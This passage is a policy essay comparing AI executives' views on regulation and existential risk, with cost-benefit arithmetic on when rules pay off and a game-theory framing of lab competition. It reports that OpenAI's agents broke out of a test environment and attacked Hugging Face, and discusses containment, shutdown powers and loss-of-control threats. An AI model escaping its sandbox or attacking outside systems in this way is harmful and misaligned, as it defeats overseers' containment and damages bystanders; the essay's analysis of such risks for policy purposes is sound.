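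Huang may well be right about the engineering, but his conclusion about law doesn't follow. Building a safe bridge is also an engineering problem, and the law determines whether the builder has to solve it before anyone drives across. In Scotland, Huang compared an unready AI system to an omelette, a car and an aeroplane engine that are "not ready to be released". The law regulates all three. An American manufacturer can't sell an engine for airliners until the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency Amodei uses as his template, has certified the design. Carmakers certify their own cars, but they must meet federal standards, and a regulator can order a recall. There is no design standard for an omelette, but health inspectors check the kitchens of restaurants that serve it.

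The argument's next step is that markets already do what a regulator would do. Huang said at Dreamforce that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, and that buyers will punish a company that releases one anyway. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him advising developers to "run as fast as you can" but to "take a pause" if things ever feel out of control.

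Huang provides some of the best evidence against this. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip and the computing power used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). The percentages are rough, but if they are close to right, market forces have so far left the labs spending a fifth of their effort on something he thinks deserves most of it. He also blamed AI's current security problems on companies releasing products before they were ready, which the market was supposed to prevent.

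The market might discipline Nvidia better than it disciplines frontier AI developers. Chip engineers check a design against a written specification before a factory makes it, because they often can't repair a flaw in finished silicon, and the company pays for its own mistakes. A frontier model has no complete specification to check against, and when it misbehaves, the victim may be a bystander. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models now owned by Nvidia, during a test that Hugging Face had not asked to take part in.

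Where markets fail, Huang relies on existing law. "We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). He mentioned civil liability and possibly criminal liability for companies that release unsafe products. Liability deters companies with a lot to lose, but it is weakest against the largest disasters. In September 2026, existing law also included California's frontier AI act and the EU's AI Act, so Huang's argument, taken literally, supports applying those too.

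The last part of the argument is that speed and safety are compatible. Huang calls the choice between them a false one, and told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He has a good point, because an unreliable agent is worth less to a customer, so some safety work is also product development. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he argues that an unsafe technology isn't an advanced one. But by saying "not faster than we should", he concedes that there is a speed above which the two conflict. Amodei would agree with Huang's statement, but he wants someone other than the developer to be able to say when it has reached that speed, a judgment Huang leaves to the developer.

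### Klein's objection and Huang's concessions

Klein pressed Huang on this. According to *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a long Chinese-language account of the interview, Klein kept returning to three problems: the labs may be unable to tell whether their own systems are safe, competition may keep them from slowing down voluntarily, and ordinary software engineering may not be enough for AI that improves itself. He cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees describe each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. It would be odd for outsiders to trust the labs to stop if the labs' own employees don't.

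Huang rejected the idea that some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to release untested products. "These are companies with agency," he said, arguing that a company that believes its product is unsafe is completely free not to launch it. He also found it strange that companies would ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law so that they could pace themselves.

This answers only part of the objection. The letter's concern was rival companies, not the American public. A lab can hold a model back, but if its competitors release theirs, it loses customers and staff while the public gets little extra safety. Huang is right that this doesn't excuse a company that releases something it believes to be dangerous, but it does make it unwise to plan on every company behaving well.

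Huang has less to offer on the labs' uncertainty about their own systems. "Don't ship the product" works when a company knows that something is wrong. If poor tests miss the problem, the company will ship the product believing it is safe. 冷眸 describes Huang as bringing each question about self-improvement back to sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software), verification, evaluation and release procedures. These are sensible, but the worry is that a model which does much of the research will also end up doing much of the verification.

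Huang conceded more in this interview than "no new laws" suggests. He said that the Hugging Face attack had exposed two engineering problems. One was containment, since the testers had not isolated the agents properly. The other was alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. If labs can't contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have to shut the ...".

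It is a harsher remedy than anything in Anthropic's framework, but it is unclear who "we" would be. A court can sometimes forbid an activity that threatens serious harm, if somebody knows about it in time to sue. No American agency has a clear power to inspect a lab's containment and close the lab if it fails. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that 鲍 describes in *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, comes closer. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system showed signs of running out of control and causing a catastrophe. But the bill is aimed at systems rather than whole laboratories. Acting on Huang's concession would require a new law, probably a stronger one than Congress is considering.

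He also backed outside safety auditors, one of the letter's requests. Judging from the interview, he seems to have meant auditors whom companies invite and can also dismiss. Still, both he and Amodei want outsiders to check the labs, and they want more testing. According to 董, Huang also said that Nvidia would never deliver computing power to a system that no human had helped to evaluate. That could be a powerful form of private regulation, because nearly every lab depends on Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia sells many of those chips to cloud companies, which rent them out, so it would need some way to learn what their customers were running. Huang has since left, and he made the promise only in an interview.

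### Products or models

When journalists in Scotland asked whether governments should regulate AI as they do social media, Huang replied that social media is a product, while AI is a technology that products run on. Health care, transport and entertainment already have their own rules, he said, so authorities should regulate the products in each field and watch for deployments that go wrong.

Regulating AI by how it is used has much in its favor. The same model can help one customer write birthday poems and another decide which patients a doctor sees first, and testing the model alone can't cover both uses. A medical regulator already knows what a wrong dose does to a patient, while a new AI agency would have to learn it. Regulating by use also avoids relying on the compute threshold, which has become a poor guide to what a model can do. A small company that uses AI only for entertainment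 wouldn't have to follow rules written with bioweapons in mind.

Regulating AI by sector works badly for the four dangers on Anthropic's list because they don't belong to any sector. Someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot to help with a cyberattack won't apply for approval of that use. Regulators can put duties on a hospital that buys an AI system, but the hospital can't see how the developer trained it or run a containment test. Only the developer can do these things, so a law about dangerous capabilities has to apply to the developer in some way.

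Regulating only products would also start too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a test environment, so a law that begins at the point of sale would not have covered them. Huang answered that companies should test in sealed laboratories, which he called "good old-fashioned engineering". But a law requiring sealed laboratories would regulate how developers handle models before there is any product, which goes beyond the limit he set.

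The line between a product and the model inside it is blurry. ChatGPT and Claude are products, but a regulator who wanted to know whether either was safe would have to test its underlying model. A strict product law for general-purpose assistants could therefore closely resemble pre-deployment approval. The distinction is sharper for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, modify and run them. These developers may sell nothing themselves, while thousands of other companies make products with their models.

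### The reasons for letting the industry grow first

Supporters of waiting usually mention startups early on. If a safety rule cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million and half from a startup with $10 million. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that startups should be free to build AI as fast as they can, and he feared that big companies would use safety rules to protect themselves from competition. Sacks's complaint about a 10^25 threshold comes from the same concern for startups.

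But legislators can deal with most of this by exempting small companies, as California and Anthropic's draft both do through revenue or spending tests. The remaining argument is about startups as customers rather than as developers. Most startups build on another company's model, so if an agency delays that model or takes it off the market, they are harmed even if they are exempt themselves.

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which builds language models for businesses and governments. In September, he criticized Amodei's request for a waiver of competition law that would let the leading labs agree on safety standards, calling the plan a "cartel by any other name", as Ingham reports. He objected to a few large companies dictating terms to everyone else, which is a narrower position than the growth-first view often attributed to him. A statute would meet part of that objection, since elected legislators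 would write the terms instead of Gomez's competitors.

Growth-first arguments are strongest for open models, where delaying regulation is also most dangerous. Huang told Klein that companies need open weights to adapt models to their own work and control their own infrastructure. By his figures, open models now have a market share of about 70%, up from 20%, and 80% of American startups use Chinese ones. He didn't define the market, and the numbers suit his argument, but open models clearly matter to smaller firms. If American law delayed American open models, many startups could download Chinese ones instead, and the law would move business abroad without making anybody safer.

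However, "take a pause" does little for an open model once it has been released. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it can't take back weights it has published. Because nobody can count on fixing an open model after something goes wrong, its developer has more reason than others to test before release, and lawmakers have less reason to wait for the first accident. Zuckerberg, for years the best-known advocate of open models, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

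Competition with China comes up in nearly every version of the case, but Trump and Huang mean different things by it. Trump wants to keep the American lead, writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS." Huang cares more about diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. He describes the industry as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, then chips, then data centres and cloud services, then models, and applications on top. He thinks the applications matter most, and that Americans should worry less about whose model is best and more about whether their hospitals, factories and law firms use AI.

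If Huang is right about diffusion, his case against frontier rules gets weaker. A hospital that has barely begun to use last year's model won't suffer much if next year's arrives three months late. Rules on the newest models would do far more damage if, as Trump believes, the country with the best model wins. Huang also told Klein that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety, because unsafe AI in either country would hurt everyone. He and Amodei both want some coordination with Beijing, but they disagree about chip exports. Huang thinks that banning them harms American companies.

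The other reason is that people would lose benefits if AI were slowed. In July 2026 Huang said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than those pessimists describe, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He was milder in March, when Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quoted him as saying "warning is good, scaring is less good". His examples of the benefits are mostly modest, such as a person with no programming skills who can now design a website or plan a new kitchen. Andreessen's October 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* goes much further and counts people whom a faster AI industry would have saved as victims of any slowdown.

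Lost benefits are a serious drawback of any rule that slows AI down, and advocates of regulation tend to mention them only briefly. But Huang objects to frightening talk, and a law need not frighten anyone. Passengers are calmer about boarding an aircraft because they know someone has inspected it. The argument is also strongest against a broad slowdown and very weak against a duty to publish test results.

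Huang likes to compare AI with the car. He told Boak that people once saw cars as killers of children, and that society then built sidewalks and crosswalks and taught children to stay out of the road. The car is a fair but grim example of regulation following growth. Congress passed the first comprehensive federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, when nearly everyone already depended on cars and about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Society was able to learn slowly because each crash killed only a few people, and everyone else could study what had gone wrong.

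Nobody in the growth-first camp has explained how large the industry has to get before regulation should begin. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion in June 2026, and Huang told Klein that $500 billion of venture capital had gone into AI companies in six months. It is hard to see this as an infant industry that a reporting requirement could kill. Growth also makes later regulation harder, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts, because every year more businesses depend on things staying as they are.

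### When waiting pays

The timing claim depends on quantities that supporters and critics rarely write down. The calculation below is illustrative, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year and would avert a share a of some harm H, which has a chance p of happening in any given year. Bringing in the rule a year earlier costs C and saves p × a × H on average. Acting early therefore pays when

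p > C / (a × H)

Suppose the rule costs $50 billion a year and would avert 30% of a $10 trillion harm, or $3 trillion. Waiting a year is then a mistake if the yearly chance of the harm is higher than about 1.7%, which is $50 billion divided by $3 trillion. For a $1 trillion harm, the same rule averts only $300 billion, so the chance has to exceed about 17%. The table shows the break-even chance for other costs and harms, again if the rule averts 30%.

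| Yearly cost of the rule | $500 billion harm | $1 trillion harm | $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| $50 billion | 33% | 17% | 1.7% |
| $500 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 17% |

The cost of a rule matters as much as the size of the harm, and it varies enormously between proposals. Testing and disclosure for a handful of developers would probably cost well under $5 billion a year. Rules become expensive when they cause delay. If AI brings benefits worth $600 billion a year, a rule that delays them all by one month costs $50 billion, and a ten-month delay costs $500 billion. So a person could reasonably tell Congress to pass a transparency law now but wait before passing rules that would slow the industry down.

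One result in the table also weakens Amodei's case. If the swarm attack he feared in September did $500 billion in damage, bringing forward a rule costing $50 billion would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the attack were above a third. To justify the more expensive parts of his programme, he has to appeal to larger catastrophes or show that this attack is very likely.

The reasoning so far assumes that society suffers the harm once and recovers. For harms of that kind, Huang's plan to add laws when something goes wrong has some merit, because lawmakers can learn from the first accident what the next rule should contain. If the harm is irreversible, economists value it by dividing the yearly loss by a discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future money. At a discount rate of 2%, a permanent loss of $2 trillion a year is equivalent to losing $100 trillion today. The $50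 billion rule is then worth its cost once the yearly chance of the harm reaches just 0.17%. Lawmakers also could not learn from an extinction, since nobody would be left to pass the next law.

Rules can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait. Suppose there is an even chance that a year of waiting would show the rule to be useless, and that repealing it once passed would take Congress ten more years. The expected cost of acting now is then the first $50 billion plus half of another $500 billion, or $300 billion. The break-even chance for the $10 trillion harm rises from 1.7% to 10%, and for the $1 trillion harm the rule never saves more than it costs. This is the growth-first camp's best argument for patience, though its members seldom make it. It assumes that lawmakers would learn something during the year. If they wouldn't, they would pass the same rule a year later with the same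 risk of getting stuck with it.

Much of the problem goes away if the rule expires. If it ends two years after the first unless Congress votes to renew it, the expected cost falls to $100 billion and the break-even chance to 3.3%. Economists have known since the 1970s that when better information is coming, it is worth giving something up to avoid a choice that can't be reversed. An expiry date keeps Congress from locking in a law before that information arrives, and a test before release does the same for the decision to release a model.

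The calculation also assumes that lawmakers can act as soon as they decide to, but a statute may take two years or more to go from bill to enforcement. If the yearly chance of the $10 trillion harm is 3%, each year of delay costs, on average, $90 billion in harm that the rule would have averted. Congress could shorten the delay by passing the law early and letting the expensive duties begin only when tests find a defined dangerous capability. The industry would pay little until then, though someone would still have to run the tests.

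None of this gives a value for p, and there is no accident record from which to estimate it. Huang puts the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero. Even if he is right, p remains unknown, because every harm in the table is far smaller than the end of the world.

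## How executives' views on existential risk line up with their views on regulation

Executives' views on existential risk only partly match their views on regulation. Amodei fears human extinction and asks for laws, while Huang dismisses that fear and resists them. The other executives fit this pattern less well. Altman, for example, has taken several positions on law without ever retracting his view that the danger is real.

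A person's p(doom), short for probability of doom, is their estimate of the chance of disaster. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Musk's at 10 to 20% and Amodei's at 10 to 25%. Huang's is zero, at least up to 2030. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to stop AI development altogether. Those statements describe how he would respond to the danger but don't give his p(doom).

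The table lists each leader's statements about existential risk beside his position on regulation. The entries for Hassabis and Zuckerberg are older than the rest, so they are weaker evidence of what each man thinks now.

| Leader | On existential risk | On law | Preferred governance | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% chance that things go very badly (September 2025); the right choices could make the risks "very small" (November 2026) | Wants federal legislation on five principles (November 2026) | A statute, outside testing and a public power to block models | Mandatory tests in 2023, then transparency laws, then blocking powers and pacing in 2026 |
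| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future (November 2026) | Welcomes a federal framework but won't wait for it (September 2026) | Limits shared by the labs, plus federal testing before release | Licensing in 2023, against prior approval in 2025, pacing in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind | Above zero and probably not negligible (July 2025) | Wants regulation aimed at the real risks (February 2026) | International research and inspection bodies | Little |
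| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–20%; rates human-level AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons (September 2026) | Supported California's SB 1047 (August 2024) | A public regulator, in principle | Signed a call for a pause in 2023 and launched xAI the same year |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Superintelligence will raise new safety concerns (July 2025) | Rules for known harms, not theoretical ones (August 2024) | The company's own judgment | More cautious about publishing model weights |
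| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia until November 2026 | 0% chance that AI ends the world by 2030 (September 2026) | Enforce existing law first, add laws when a deployment goes wrong (September 2026) | Product rules, market discipline and outside auditors | Urged new laws in January 2023, rejected them on 15 September 2026, then softened |

The leaders were worried about AI before they agreed that its development should slow down. Amodei published his essay on slowing down on 12 September 2026, and Musk quickly posted "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk also repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all tasks, threatens mankind more than nuclear weapons do. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, according to Constantin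 (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft then posted that he welcomed "deliberate pacing", Kanchwala notes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

None of this committed anyone to supporting a statute, since a person could agree with what Amodei wrote about speed and still want the companies to slow down by private agreement. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless distrusted the requests for regulation, saying that tech companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

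### Altman's route from licences to shared limits

In February 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Soon afterwards he called on governments to regulate its development.

In May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would issue licences for AI projects above some level of capability and could revoke them. The government would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check compliance. That month he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

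Altman also co-wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that month with co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and warned that applying similar standards to far less powerful technology could weaken it. They also suggested an agreement to limit annual growth in frontier capability. Altman had therefore raised something like pacing more than three years before he backed Amodei's essay.

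Even then, his support for regulation had limits. About a week after the Senate hearing, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

Altman sounded quite different when he testified to the Senate in May 2025. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and that he wanted one light federal framework that would let companies move quickly. His positions in the two hearings were not exact opposites, because Cruz had described a broad and burdensome regime, whereas the 2023 licence was only for the most capable systems. But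 a licence is a form of prior approval, and in 2025 Altman did not offer the senators a narrower version.

In late 2025, OpenAI was about as concerned about catastrophe as it had been in 2023, but it now looked first to the labs to reduce the risk. Its *AI progress and recommendations* called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. The first remedy it listed was for the frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles.

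After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company backed California's SB 53 in August 2026 and asked the state to go further by adding monitoring of models still in development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In early September, Altman told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. He also said he didn't want to go "too doomer" and described his company as "the pragmatic centrists".

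In posts on 14 September, he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. This is a real improvement on earlier company frameworks, which concentrated on the release of finished models, because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

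Altman also named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. Humanity could lose control to AI, or a single person or company could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. The second fear helps explain why he is wary of strict approval rules, since they would let an agency decide who may use the strongest models. When *Politico* asked him in October how his view of new rules differed from Anthropic's, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits and for people's freedom to use the technology. He would accept scams and even major hacks, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

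That line is defensible, and Amodei's proposals also concern catastrophes. But the same weakness can lead to a small hack or a large one, which is why Amodei worries about a stronger version of the Hugging Face swarm. A company that treats the small hack as a bounded risk may not learn it was wrong until a large one happens.

Altman published his latest position, written with Brockman, on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or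 what would happen to a lab that ignored the rules. The requirement to prove safeguards first looks a lot like the licence of 2023, but the proposal names no body to issue it.

The proposed yardstick has a problem of its own. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which is another way of writing the pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

Here the loss is the model's average error per token, measured in natural logarithms. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower scores are better. Labs can use perplexity to compare models tested on the same text, but it is a strange way to measure AI "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, though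 those models were nowhere near superintelligent. Someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead over humans in, say, cyberattack or persuasion.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it comic that Altman complains about the speed of AI progress while running one of the biggest labs. Altman can reply that OpenAI halted both the training and the testing of its strongest models when an agent escaped its test environment in September, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. OpenAI also argues that careful labs will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules. But this is an argument for rules that bind every lab, and a voluntary agreement can't bind labs that don't want to join.

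At the end of 2026, Altman supports a federal law that includes government testing before release, California's transparency law, independent auditors, shared limits among the labs and international standards. He told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even while they compete. He has not renewed his call for an agency that can refuse permission, which was the central element of his 2023 plan. Under OpenAI's June plan, the developer still decides what to do after a bad test result.

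The timing of Altman's changes in position fits two explanations. A critic can say that he followed the politics, since he asked for licences when Congress was alarmed, dropped the request when a Republican Senate wanted speed, and became cautious again after a scandal at his own company. A defender can say that he followed the evidence, because little had gone wrong by May 2025 and a great deal had by September 2026. His response to a bill that lets an agency stop an OpenAI model would be more informative, particularly if Congress turns Amodei's November principles into such a bill.

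### Huang's zero and Hinton's 10%

In an excerpt of the CBS News interview released a few days after Dreamforce, Huang put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0% and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his remarks weeks earlier at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. President Trump phoned him on stage there and called the fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't adopt the word, but he said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

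Dina treats the newer remark as a hardening, and its tone was harder, but the two statements don't contradict each other. A company can lose control of a system in a way that ruins its customers and leaves the world intact, and it should then pause. But "no scientific basis" doesn't imply that the risk is zero. If nobody has good evidence about a risk, the estimate should be uncertain, and there is no special reason to set it at zero.

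Huang surely didn't mean "zero percent" literally. No evidence can change a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so zero stays zero. In conversation "zero percent" usually means "too small to worry about". If he meant one chance in a thousand between September 2026 and the end of 2030, that is about 0.023% a year. On the assumptions used earlier for a permanent loss of $2 trillion a year, a rule costing $5 billion a year would be worth it at that level, since its break-even chance is about 0.017%, but a rule costing $50 billion a year would not, since its break-even chance is 0.17%. Someone who puts the risk at "zero percent" in this loose sense may therefore still have reason to support testing and disclosure rules.

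A few days later, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks. Huang said the figure had no grounding in science or research and, as Dina quotes him, "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that". Huang brought up Hinton's 2016 advice that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than people. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has since admitted he got the timing wrong.

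The radiology example is a fair criticism. Hinton overestimated how quickly a technology would displace people in a field he didn't work in, and p(doom) estimates involve the same kind of guess. But it is only one forecast. Hinton also spent decades defending neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end, and Huang's company became enormously valuable because Hinton was right.

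Calling the estimate irresponsible is different from calling it wrong. Huang thinks that alarm hurts the industry, and unfounded alarm would do so without any benefit. But if the chance were near 10%, keeping quiet about it would be irresponsible, so he has to show that the number is much too high before the charge holds. The lack of research behind the estimate doesn't show that, and there is no research behind 0% either. Zuckerberg made the same charge against Musk in 2017, when he called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

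### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The estimates of existential risk refer to different events. Amodei's range of 10 to 25%, given in October 2023, was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether because AI slipped out of control or because people or states misused it. Musk has spoken of AI ending humanity. Klein's version of Hinton's estimate concerned the destruction of society, which some people might survive, and Huang was talking about the end of the world. A war started with AI weapons that killed a billion people would probably count for Amodei but not for Huang.

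The periods differ as well. Huang's estimate stops at 2030. Hinton gave 10 to 20% for human extinction within thirty years in December 2024, while Amodei and Musk have usually named no date at all. If P is the total chance over T years and the danger is the same each year, then

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Spread over thirty years, it is about 0.35% a year, or 1.4% over four years. Hinton could therefore hold to 10% over thirty years and differ from Huang by less than two percentage points over the period Huang was asked about. The danger is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If it grows as AI becomes more powerful, the gap before 2030 is smaller still, but if a takeover is likely soon after AI begins to improve itself, the gap could be much larger.

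The yearly figure of 0.35% is also about twice the break-even chance of 0.17% for the $50 billion rule. Someone who accepts the assumptions behind that calculation, and Hinton's low figure over his longest period, already has reason to support a fairly expensive law. Raising p(doom) from 10% to 25% would not change that conclusion.

What people assume about policy matters more. Suppose two executives agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a good law and 4% with one. The first is 90% sure that Congress will pass the law, so her overall estimate is

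0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

The second thinks Congress has only a 10% chance of passing the law, so the same arithmetic puts his estimate of the risk at 18.4%. His estimate is higher because he is more pessimistic about Congress, though a journalist would call him the pessimist about AI. Both have the same reason to support the law, which is that it would reduce the risk by 16 percentage points. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, but he has also written that the right choices could make the risks very small. These statements are compatible if he, too, doubts that people will make the right choices.

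The executives also don't share a method for estimating the risk. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave 10 to 20% to account for what other people in the field believed. Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10 or 20%. The two estimates aren't independent, since Musk took his number from Hinton. Hassabis declined to give a figure in July 2025 because it would imply precision that doesn't exist.

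Forecasters can disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI even when they share a definition and a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and the debate did little to bring the groups together. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, so the estimates may have changed a lot. The lasting disagreement is still discouraging, because the participants' shared definition removed most of the confusion that surrounds the executives' numbers.

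### How far risk views predict positions on law

Six executives are too few to establish a statistical relationship, and they are not a random sample. Someone who thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone would be unlikely to run a company that builds it, or to stay in the job for long. Someone who thought it harmless would see little need for a safety team. Most of those who remain worry about the danger and say so, but are hopeful enough to continue.

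As expected, Amodei, who gives the highest estimate of existential risk, wants the most legal regulation, and Huang, who gives the lowest, wants the least. Hassabis loosely fits this pattern. Some executives between the two extremes don't, and these exceptions are more useful than averages for understanding how executives reach their positions.

Musk is very worried about existential risk from AI but has resisted particular AI laws. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the strongest models, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, although he called it a tough decision. But in 2025 his company xAI agreed to only the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice and complained that other parts would harm innovation. At the end of that year, xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish information about their training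 data. These positions are consistent, because rules on copyright or data disclosure do nothing to stop an AI takeover. "Supports AI regulation" therefore covers too many kinds of rules to be predicted from an executive's p(doom).

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm, because it wanted such rules set at the federal level. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared it would write useless requirements into law. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both spoken at length about catastrophic risk, yet neither lab fully supported the bill. Elon Musk, whose company competed with theirs, did support it.

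Huang has the opposite mismatch. He thinks talk of extinction is unscientific, yet he backs third-party safety auditors and says labs that cannot contain their experiments must close. These positions don't depend on existential risk, because an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is a defective product even if it could never threaten humanity, and auditors look for defects. Aviation safety law was likewise passed without any theory that aircraft might end the world. Legislators who want votes from people like Huang would do better to talk about hacked hospitals than about extinction.

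Altman is concerned about the risk but prefers to let companies decide, at least for now, and in March 2025 Amodei sounded a little like him. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described how Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy first and other companies had followed within months, which he offered as evidence that a careful company can set an example. His fear of AI did not grow between then and 2026, but his view of whether the example would be enough changed.

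Another remark Amodei made at that event shows how he differs from Huang more clearly than any percentage does. He said developers can test a model in advance, but "there's no way to be sure" what it can do, and they don't know until a million people are using it. Models are unlike ordinary code, some of which programmers can prove correct. Huang holds that AI is a computing system like others and that verification will catch its faults. If he is right, a competent developer can vouch for its own product, and an inspector will mostly repeat the work. Even an honest developer's assurance is worth much less if Amodei is right.

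Amodei's view that models are unpredictable creates a problem for his own side, because an agency that tests a model for a few weeks can't be sure what the model will do either. Someone could agree with him about this and still prefer Lifland's cap on computing power, or a long pause, to any system that relies on tests.

Executives' views on regulation also depend on their fears about power, which are separate from their views on existential risk. Altman fears that one company or country will use AI to dominate the rest, and he said in October that things could go horribly wrong if people were shut out of the technology's benefits and of control over their future. Amodei also fears concentrated power and would limit the agency by law, while Altman has so far preferred to withhold its power to say no. Two people who agreed on the chance of extinction could still disagree about which approach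 is safer, because one worries more about a reckless lab and the other about an official who can choose which labs survive.

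## What economic theory says about leaving safety to companies

Amodei and Huang could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about what its developer would do with it. Economists would call much of the danger an externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction. A company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, while other people bear most of the risk. According to an interpretation on the legal affairs site Lawfare, Amodei would limit government intervention to market failures. These include collective action problems, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Huang thinks customers and courts already penalize companies for the harm they do. The two men therefore disagree mostly about how much a company gains by hurrying and how much it would lose if something went wrong.

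### Two companies and a temptation

Suppose two companies can each be careful or fast. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and show what one company earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Company is fast | 4 | 2 |

A company that chooses speed earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is also fast. So both companies choose speed and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI labs.

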